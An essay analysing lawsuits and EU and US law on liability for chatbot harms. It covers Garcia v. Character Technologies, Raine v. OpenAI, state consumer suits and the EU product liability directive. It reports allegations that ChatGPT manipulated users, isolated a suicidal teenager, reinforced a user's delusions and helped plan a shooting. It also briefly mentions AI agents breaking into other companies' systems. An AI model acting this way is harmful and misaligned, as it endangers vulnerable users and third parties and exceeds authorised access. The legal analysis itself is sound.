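American courts generally don't treat ideas as products. One court, for example, refused to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in *Dungeons & Dragons* books. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida followed this rule for the ideas expressed in Character.AI's chats, but held that the app is a product so far as Garcia's claims concern its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms. Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful chats were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

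The distinction between a chatbot's design and what it says works well for age checks but less well for a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users. That tendency also results from design, but it does harm entirely through the chatbot's words. A company required to make its chatbot disagree with suicidal users has to change what the chatbot says.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim. In its motion, which the American think tank AEI quotes, the company pointed out that courts had repeatedly dismissed claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count.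 She cited an opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that software that carries out a person's decision to exclude a message may differ from an AI tool that itself determines what to exclude.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises this part of the ruling, and the free-speech group FIRE's page on the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the analysis "cursory". The critics have a point, because if chatbot output has no free-speech protection, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise it. But that protection wouldn't necessarily cover a decision to offer romantic role-play to 13-year-olds without checking their ages.

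The argument about speech also creates a problem for a company that wants to avoid blame. If the chatbot's words express the company's message, the company has to take responsibility for them, but its claim to be speaking is weaker if nobody there chose the words. Relying on the users' right to listen partly avoids this problem. Whether or not the words count as the company's speech, the people who chose the training and the safeguards can still deserve blame for those choices.

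### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, 16, began using ChatGPT in September 2024, partly as a study aid, according to the law firm Tyson Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT systematically isolated Adam from the people he loved. They say, for example, that ChatGPT discouraged him when he thought of leaving a sign for his family to notice.

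The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to one week to get ahead of a launch by Google, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. In an amended complaint, they alleged that OpenAI had once instructed its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but later instructed them to stay in the conversation.

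There is a case for staying in the conversation, since crisis counsellors do the same and a refusal could leave a desperate person feeling abandoned. But the policy is dangerous if a chatbot's safeguards weaken as the conversation gets longer, which OpenAI acknowledged can happen on the day the Raines sued. How much its managers are to blame depends largely on when they learned this. Managers who knew when they told the model to keep talking took a serious risk with other people's lives, but any who found out only after Adam's death may have been careless about testing, or not at fault at all.

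OpenAI filed its formal answer in November 2025 and denied causing Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. It also called his use of ChatGPT "misuse", because its terms require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid users to get around its safeguards.

The Raines rely partly on strict product liability, so they could win without proving that anyone deserves blame. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

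In February 2026, a judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others, although the Raines objected. The order in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) paused all 12 until a single trial judge took charge of them. It did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. In October 2026, lawyers were still filing new cases that they expected to join the group.

### Nine states sue OpenAI

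On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Stan reports that the complaint alleges ChatGPT contributed to suicides and mass shootings, and that it seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) describes the case as a consumer-protection suit with ten counts. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

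Later that month, Florida's attorney general asked for an order to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports. He has also widened a separate investigation to consider criminal charges, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026).

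Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. They sued in their own courts, but they share lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main allegation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states say that whistleblowers and other insiders had pointed out the dangers, and that OpenAI kept releasing models without enough testing. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a count about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

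A state that sues over deception avoids one of the hardest problems in the families' cases, because it can show that a safety claim was false without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Deception is also more closely tied to blame, since a manager who advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers after reading tests that show the opposite deserves blame even if no teenager comes to harm. But consumer-protection law often doesn't require an intent to deceive, so a state could win against a company whose managers sincerely believed what they said.

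### The user's choices and the cause of a suicide

The San Francisco group of lawsuits began with a request about eight cases, five of them about deaths. Only two of the eight users were minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). It would be disrespectful to assume that the others, who were adults, couldn't make their own choices because they confided in a chatbot. But a user's choice excuses the company less if its product helped create the false beliefs behind it. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who survived, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them.

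"Misuse" is a poor description of what happened in Adam Raine's case. Manufacturers generally have to plan for misuse they can foresee, and a company that knows teenagers use its chatbot for homework can foresee that some will use it without asking their parents first. A court can treat Adam's actions as one cause of his death without concluding that a boy in crisis deserves blame.

It is harder to prove that someone would have lived without the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Some of them would die even if every reply were perfect, so a death soon after such a conversation doesn't by itself show that the conversation caused it.

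Details from the transcript can be better evidence of the chatbot's role. If a chatbot persuades a boy not to let his family find out he is in danger, it removes a chance of rescue. A person's history matters too. According to Tech Justice Law, Mathias Habib, who died at 15, had no history of mental illness, and the police found no family or emotional cause. That makes explanations other than the chatbot less likely but doesn't rule them out, since teenagers often hide their distress.

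OpenAI could also point out that ChatGPT probably talks some people out of suicide. If it prevents more deaths than it contributes to, withdrawing it would lead to more deaths. But this wouldn't excuse OpenAI for leaving out an easy-to-add safeguard that would have saved Adam without harming the others.

### A third party's crime

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The widow of one of the victims has also sued, and says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

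OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida State University shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over the shooting, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow suing OpenAI has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company from liability (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

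The gunman deserves by far the most blame, but someone at OpenAI may deserve some too. A librarian who tells a man when the student canteen is busiest has done nothing wrong, but if he has just told her that he wants to shoot people there, she should refuse to answer and call the police. Which of these situations OpenAI's more closely resembles depends on what else the gunman wrote, and on whether anyone had arranged for the software or the staff to notice it.

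Suzanne Adams's case is different because the victim was the user's mother. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. According to one lawsuit, ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Her estate and his have both sued, so the man who killed her is a victim in one of the cases. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the case brought by Soelberg's estate while the state cases continue (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

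Adams never agreed to ChatGPT's terms and could not have protected herself by using the chatbot more carefully. Her family therefore has the same argument for strict liability as a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot.

### What a company owes when its software flags a user

If nobody at OpenAI read the 377 flags that monitoring software put on Adam's messages, nobody there knew he was in danger. But people did decide what would happen after a flag. If they knew that flags on suicidal teenagers' messages led to nothing, they can deserve blame for his death even if they had never heard of him.

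A company can't simply report everyone its software flags. Suppose it screens 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. The software catches nine of the ten but also flags one in every 10,000 innocent users, or about 10,000 people. Only about one flag in 1,100 is then correct. Reporting every flagged user to the police would seriously harm the innocent ones and make the nine real cases hard to find.

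Other responses do much less harm when the software is wrong. The chatbot could stop answering questions about possible targets. Trained staff could read the most worrying conversations and call the police if someone has named a victim or a date. For a suicidal user, the chatbot could stop a role-play and give a crisis line number. Telling a teenager's parents is a harder decision, because it could save one child but endanger another whose parents are violent.

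A company has less excuse for not acting when someone has warned it about a specific user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it suspended his account the day before she sued, as soon as it heard about the situation. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. A judge kept the account blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If her lawyer is right, OpenAI can't defend the delay by pointing to the number of false alarms, because it had a specific warning about one man.

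### What naming an executive adds

Altman is a defendant in the San Francisco cases as well as Florida's. Suing him personally adds little to the families' chances of compensation, since OpenAI has far more money than most defendants. Suing individuals can matter more when a company has few assets left. Garcia, for example, alleged that Character.AI's founders had returned to Google and left behind "a shell of a company".

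Suing an executive doesn't always mean a court will examine what that person did. Garcia tried to bring the founders into court under a rule that treats a company and its owners as one when the owners control it completely and misuse its separate legal status. Conway gave her time to gather evidence that the rule applied. Though useful for that purpose, the rule is a poor way to judge what each founder deserves, because it would have counted the company's acts as the founders' own.

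The allegation that Altman overruled staff who wanted more testing is much better suited to a judgement about blame, because it describes one person's decision. If it is true, and the staff had told him about serious dangers, Altman deserves more blame than an engineer who followed the new schedule. He deserves less than he would in that case if the staff only wanted more time on general principle. Naming him also makes it harder for OpenAI to answer as a company without anyone explaining the decision.

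The best-known person could also become a scapegoat. Florida wants a court to declare Altman and ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A chief executive is responsible for how the company is run, but that doesn't show he knew what every safety team had found. Focusing on him could also let less famous managers avoid questions about what they did.

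### Money, chat logs and changes to the product

Compensation can pay for a funeral, therapy and time away from work. For families who mainly want to know what happened, a settlement may be a serious loss if it ends the case before the company has to hand over its documents. Garcia's settlement left the public with no finding about what Google or the founders knew. She may still have been right to accept it, since a bereaved mother has no duty to spend years in court for the public's benefit.

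A family can learn from chat logs what their child was going through. Garcia testified that her lawyers had read the messages Sewell sent in his last minutes, but that she could not, because Character Technologies claimed they were "trade secrets". Any secret that a boy's own words could reveal seems unlikely to outweigh his mother's wish to read them. The logs of living users need more protection. In the stalking case, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the man's logs only to the woman's legal team.

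Logs show what a chatbot wrote, but not why the company thought it was safe to release. Mathias Habib's father asks, "So what is the purpose of engaging with children?" The people who decided to let children use ChatGPT can answer that question, and their test results and emails would help a court judge the answer.

Changes to the product come too late for the family's own child but can protect others. In her testimony, Garcia asked Congress to require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols, and to ban romantic or sensual chatbot conversations with children. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in acute distress, but they work only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. Character.AI made a much bigger change that November, when it stopped open-ended chats for under-18s. Both companies acted while facing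 lawsuits and before any jury reached a verdict, so a family may be able to get a safer product without first proving who was to blame.

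## Product liability law and the EU's proposals for AI

American families who sue over a chatbot still have to persuade a judge that software is a product. In the EU, software counts as a product under Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. The directive requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, including AI systems, even if nobody was careless. In 2022, the European Commission also proposed a companion AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over careless design or use of AI, but it later withdrew the proposal.

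### Software as a product

The directive's definition of a product includes all movable things, electricity, raw materials, software, and the digital files that control machines such as 3D printers. Software counts whether customers install it, use it online or buy it inside a car. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A digital service that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, can count as a component.

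Free, open-source software is exempt if people develop and supply it outside any commercial activity. The exemption would cover two volunteers who wrote a triage program for village clinics, provided they published the code for anyone to use and change. But a company that builds their code into something it sells is liable for defects in the code. A company is also liable for defects in a free app if users provide personal data in exchange and the company uses that data for, say, advertising.

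Information does not count as a product. In *VI v KRONE*, a 2021 case under the old law, an Austrian newspaper column recommended treating rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. A reader who left it on her foot for about three hours had a painful skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product.

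It is unclear whether the reader would have a claim if a chatbot had given her the same advice. The preamble to the new directive excludes the content of e-books and media files, but it describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution". A chatbot composes its answer by running, so its bad advice looks more like a malfunction than a misprint in a book. A company could reply that the words hurt the reader, as they did in the newspaper case. The Florida judge in the Garcia case faced a similar problem when she separated an app's design from the ideas in its chats, and European courts will have to decide for themselves how to make that distinction.

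### Who has to pay

An injured person can claim from the manufacturer of the finished product and from the maker of a defective component, and each can be liable for the whole loss. This solves much of the problem of long supply chains. In the earlier example, the model had a 40% chance of being at fault and the sensors 35%. If both were parts of one product, there would be a 75% chance that the product was defective, and the victim wouldn't need to know which part failed.

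If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's official representative in the EU. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable. A shop has to pay only if no liable company in the EU can be identified and the shop doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. None of these companies can use a contract to avoid liability to the victim.

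A hospital that merely uses an AI system is not on this list. It could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the system without the developer's involvement, for instance by retraining a model designed for adult patients on children's records and then using it in a children's ward. Otherwise, a patient who thinks the hospital used the system carelessly has to rely on ordinary national law.

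### When a product is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so it is close to the American consumer expectations test. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, including misuse. The European Parliament and Council give the examples of machine operators losing concentration and children behaving as children foreseeably do. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a chatbot company couldn't rely on a line in its terms that forbids children to use the chatbot without permission.

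Courts must also take account of a product's ability to go on learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when the behaviour causes harm. If one of Matthias's learning lifts crushed a passenger's hand, its maker couldn't escape by pointing out that the lift had taught itself to close its doors faster. (The executive stuck on the 34th floor would still get nothing, because a missed meeting is a purely financial loss.)

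Product liability is less strict than it sounds, because the public is not entitled to expect software that never makes a mistake. A tumour-detection program that misses fewer tumours than any radiologist may not be defective, in which case the patients whose tumours it misses have no claim against its maker. Britain's rules for self-driving cars are more generous to victims, because the insurer pays whether or not the car had a defect.

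Courts may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This rule could matter a great deal for software, because every customer may have an identical copy. One patient's successful case could spare thousands of others from having to prove the same defect again.

### Evidence and presumptions

Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Because the manufacturer usually has most of the evidence, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose what is relevant. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. It can also require the manufacturer to present technical evidence in an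 understandable form.

The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. This can include not keeping a log that the law requires.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

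A further presumption applies in complicated cases. If the evidence is still excessively hard to interpret after disclosure, a claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. To prove this difficulty, someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works. The presumption will help most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability, and may add very little where "more likely than not" is already enough.

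A manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that Finland and Sweden proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", although the directive doesn't expressly let countries change that threshold.

### Unknowable defects and later updates

A manufacturer can avoid paying by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company itself knew.

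This defence suits cases where no known test would have revealed the defect. Developers of AI systems will be tempted to use it because they can't predict everything a neural network will do, but they shouldn't often succeed. If a car fails to recognise wheelchairs at dusk, its maker may never have thought to test for that, but anyone could have discovered the defect by driving the car past a wheelchair at dusk.

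Countries can exclude the defence. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, updated in August 2026, list nine that have chosen to keep it: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Finland has never had it and doesn't plan to introduce it.

Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that appear after a product goes on sale. Software is an exception while its maker can still update it. The maker must pay for harm caused by a faulty update or by the lack of a safety update. A company has no duty to issue updates as such, so it may stop supporting an old robot, but it risks liability if it does. If the owner ignores an update and gets hurt, the court can reduce the compensation or refuse it. A hacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer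 owes.

People have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and an AI system's continued learning can count as such a modification.

### Which losses count

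Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, such as depression that needs treatment. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work. Someone who loses photographs because of a faulty program can claim the cost of recovering them. Victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, as they did under the old law (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

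The manufacturer must cover all material losses that follow from the damage, such as medical bills and lost wages. Each country decides whether to add compensation for pain and suffering.

### Which countries and products the new rules cover

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market, or first put to commercial use, after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left out products launched that day, and Reed Smith reports that the EU has since corrected it. AI systems already on sale stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial upgrade can turn an old system into a new product, so many may not remain under them for long.

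A directive binds governments, and each must pass its own law before people can use the rules against a company. The deadline is 9 December 2026. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven that had taken only first steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and it was published on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky.

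At least four of the 27 EU countries were ready in early December, and others with advanced drafts, such as the Netherlands and Slovakia, may also have finished. In a country that misses the deadline, judges should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. But they can't apply the directive directly to a private company, so an injured person could lose a case there that they would win in Germany.

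### The 2022 AI Liability Directive

The Commission's other proposal, of 28 September 2022, would have left each country's fault-based law in place. Victims would still have had to show that someone failed to take the care the law required, but they would have had two kinds of help in doing so.

Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing harm. A victim could have asked for such an order before deciding whether to sue, if the company had already refused to provide the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed the order during a lawsuit, the court would have presumed that it had broken the relevant duty of care.

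The proposal would also have helped victims through a "presumption of causality". Suppose a victim shows that a developer trained its system on unsuitable data and that the system then made a harmful mistake. It may be impossible to prove that better data would have prevented that particular mistake, but the court could have presumed so if it was reasonably likely. The victim would still have had to prove that the mistake caused the injury, and the developer could have rebutted the presumption.

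### Rosa's claim under both texts

The case of Rosa, the patient with nausea and back pain whom a hospital's triage model ranked low, shows how the two texts differ. Suppose the 2022 proposal had become law and the model went on sale in 2027. Suppose also that, among patients having a heart attack, the model gives a low rank to 12 of every 100 women but only 4 of every 100 men.

| Step | Directive 2024/2853 | 2022 proposal |
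|---|---|---|
| Choosing a defendant | The vendor | The vendor, the hospital or both |
| What Rosa must establish | The model was defective and this injured her | The defendant was at fault and this injured her |
| Getting the test results | The court orders disclosure once her claim is plausible | The same, because the EU's AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use |
| If the vendor refuses | The court presumes a defect | The court presumes a breach of the vendor's duty |
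| Using the test results | She argues that the public may expect the model to recognise women's heart attacks about as well as men's | She argues that the vendor broke a duty, such as the AI Act's requirements for training data |
| Linking this to her injury | The court presumes the link if such a defect typically leads to this kind of heart damage | The court can presume that the breach led to the low rank, but she must prove that the low rank led to the heart damage |
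| The vendor's best reply | Nobody could have discovered the defect | It took all the care the law required |

The link is hard to prove because a model that worked as well for women as this one does for men would still miss 4 women in 100. This model misses 12, so for any woman it missed, there is a two-in-three chance (8 out of 12) that the defect made the difference. That might satisfy a court even without a presumption. If the model missed 7 women in 100, the chance would be only 3 in 7, and Rosa would need the presumption to win. The vendor could then use the same figures to try to rebut it.

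The vendor's conduct matters much more under the 2022 proposal. If the vendor never compared the results for women and men, it was probably at fault, and Rosa could win under either text. But it may have tested the model on every suitable record it could get, from 50 women and 50 men, and found that the model missed three of the women and two of the men. A gap that small could easily be chance, and a careful company might reasonably have released the model. In that case, Rosa's fault-based claim would probably fail.

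She could still win under the 2024 directive, because liability depends on how safe the model is, however careful its maker was. The vendor couldn't rely on the defence that the defect was unknowable if larger collections of records elsewhere would have revealed the gap.

The 2022 proposal would have helped Rosa more if the hospital was at fault. If the vendor had told hospitals to have a nurse recheck every low-ranked patient after 30 minutes, and the hospital had not done so, Rosa could have used the proposal's presumption against it. She can still sue the hospital for negligence today, but she has to prove every link herself.

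### How the proposal failed

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems liable without fault. The Commission instead proposed fault-based liability, and the proposal then waited for the AI Act to pass, according to *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's page tracking the proposal.

In September 2024 the European Parliament published a further study, written by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker at the request of its legal affairs committee. The study recommended covering general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability, and suggested replacing the proposed directive with a regulation on liability for all software. Unlike a directive, a regulation applies directly in every EU country, so it would have avoided some of the present unevenness between countries.

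Different accounts date the withdrawal to February, summer or October 2025. In February the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It planned to complete such withdrawals within about six months, which probably explains the summer date. The withdrawal became official on 6 October, when a notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

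Parliament was divided even before then. In May 2025 its consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to reject it. In July Parliament published another study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, by the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini. He thought a fault-based directive would do little for victims and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with one operator, identifiable in advance, whom victims could sue. Hacker's study also found the Commission's proposal inadequate, but Bertolini went further towards strict liability.

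The argument resumed in 2026 after AI agents broke into other companies' systems. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a debate in the Parliament on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable and don't call it innovative. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook and complained that the other parties were "screaming for more regulation".

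Van Sparrentak's comparison supports the 2024 directive better than it supports a new act, because the directive already treats a dangerous AI product like a dangerous charger. A new act would need to be justified by the harms the directive leaves out. Kokalari is right that AI companies have plenty of rules to follow, but the AI Act doesn't give injured people a right to compensation, and the EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. A company can also obey every rule in the Act and still injure someone.

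### AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

California dealt with a narrower problem in AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. This prevents companies from using the responsibility gap as a legal defence. If a delivery robot took an unexpected route and hit a pedestrian, its owner can't avoid liability just because no person chose the route.

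The statute doesn't make anyone liable who otherwise wouldn't be. The pedestrian must still prove negligence, a product defect or some other ground for a claim. The company can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the accident, that the robot didn't cause the injury, or that someone else was partly at fault. A lawyer may be able to present much of the argument the statute forbids as an argument about foreseeability.

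The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let victims, as well as federal and state attorneys general, sue developers in federal court. Some claims would require proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care in design or warnings, while another would cover unreasonably dangerous defects without proof of carelessness. Companies that use AI systems could also be liable, for example if they substantially modified one. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

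### Fault, payment, explanation and repair

All four texts are mainly about money, though they differ in how much they depend on fault.

| Text | Does it depend on fault? | Payment | Explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2024/2853 | No | A right to compensation for listed losses | Evidence for people who sue | Pressure to issue safety updates |
| 2022 proposal (withdrawn) | Yes, though courts could presume it | Easier claims under national law | Evidence about high-risk systems, even before a lawsuit | None |
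| AB 316 | Only if the underlying claim does | One defence fewer | None | None |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | For some claims | A federal right to sue | Evidence through ordinary lawsuits | Mostly indirect pressure |

None of these measures addresses desert in much depth. Even the 2022 proposal would have judged fault by a legal standard of care, so a court wouldn't have needed to ask what any employee knew.

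Answerability requires more than disclosure. Rosa could learn from the vendor's test results that it had records from just 50 women, but she couldn't use the directive to make a manager explain why that seemed enough. Other patients would learn something only if a case reached a final judgment on appeal, which governments must publish.

The 2024 directive removes one obstacle to repair by barring courts from presuming that a product was defective just because the company later updated or recalled it. A company that restores a customer's lost data free of charge may also owe nothing for the loss, which gives it a reason to restore the data quickly. But no one can use the directive to get a dangerous model withdrawn or a medical record corrected.

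### Harms outside the directive

Discrimination alone doesn't give anyone a claim under the 2024 directive. If a lender's model rejects a woman because of her sex, she hasn't suffered harm to her health or property. She may have rights under equality law, and EU court rulings on credit scores give her a right to an explanation, but the directive's presumptions won't help her. The 2022 proposal might have helped her, because it would have applied to any loss that a country's fault-based law already covered.

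Purely financial losses are also excluded. If Air Canada's chatbot had misled a passenger in Vienna, she would have to rely on contract or consumer law to get her money back, as would someone who followed a chatbot's ruinous investment advice. Some limit is sensible because one wrong answer could cost a million users money, and insurers could not easily price that risk. But this exclusion applies whatever the size of the loss, whether it is €600 or a family's savings.

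The rules on testing are less clear. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means a first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. If an unreleased model does damage during an internal test, the company could argue that the model hadn't yet been put into service. If a test car like Uber's killed a pedestrian in the EU, her family could respond that driving on public roads to develop a commercial service is already a commercial activity. That argument is reasonable, but the Court of Justice might have to decide it.

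The debate revived after break-ins in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face can't claim under the directive because only human beings can. Its customers could claim for lost personal files, but not for files they used for work. Bringing back the 2022 proposal wouldn't necessarily have compensated them either, since they would still have had to find someone at fault.

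Someone injured by a defect that nobody could have discovered will also go uncompensated in most of the countries that have settled their rules so far. So will someone with a valid claim against a bankrupt defendant. The directive allows governments to set up compensation funds for both groups, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.
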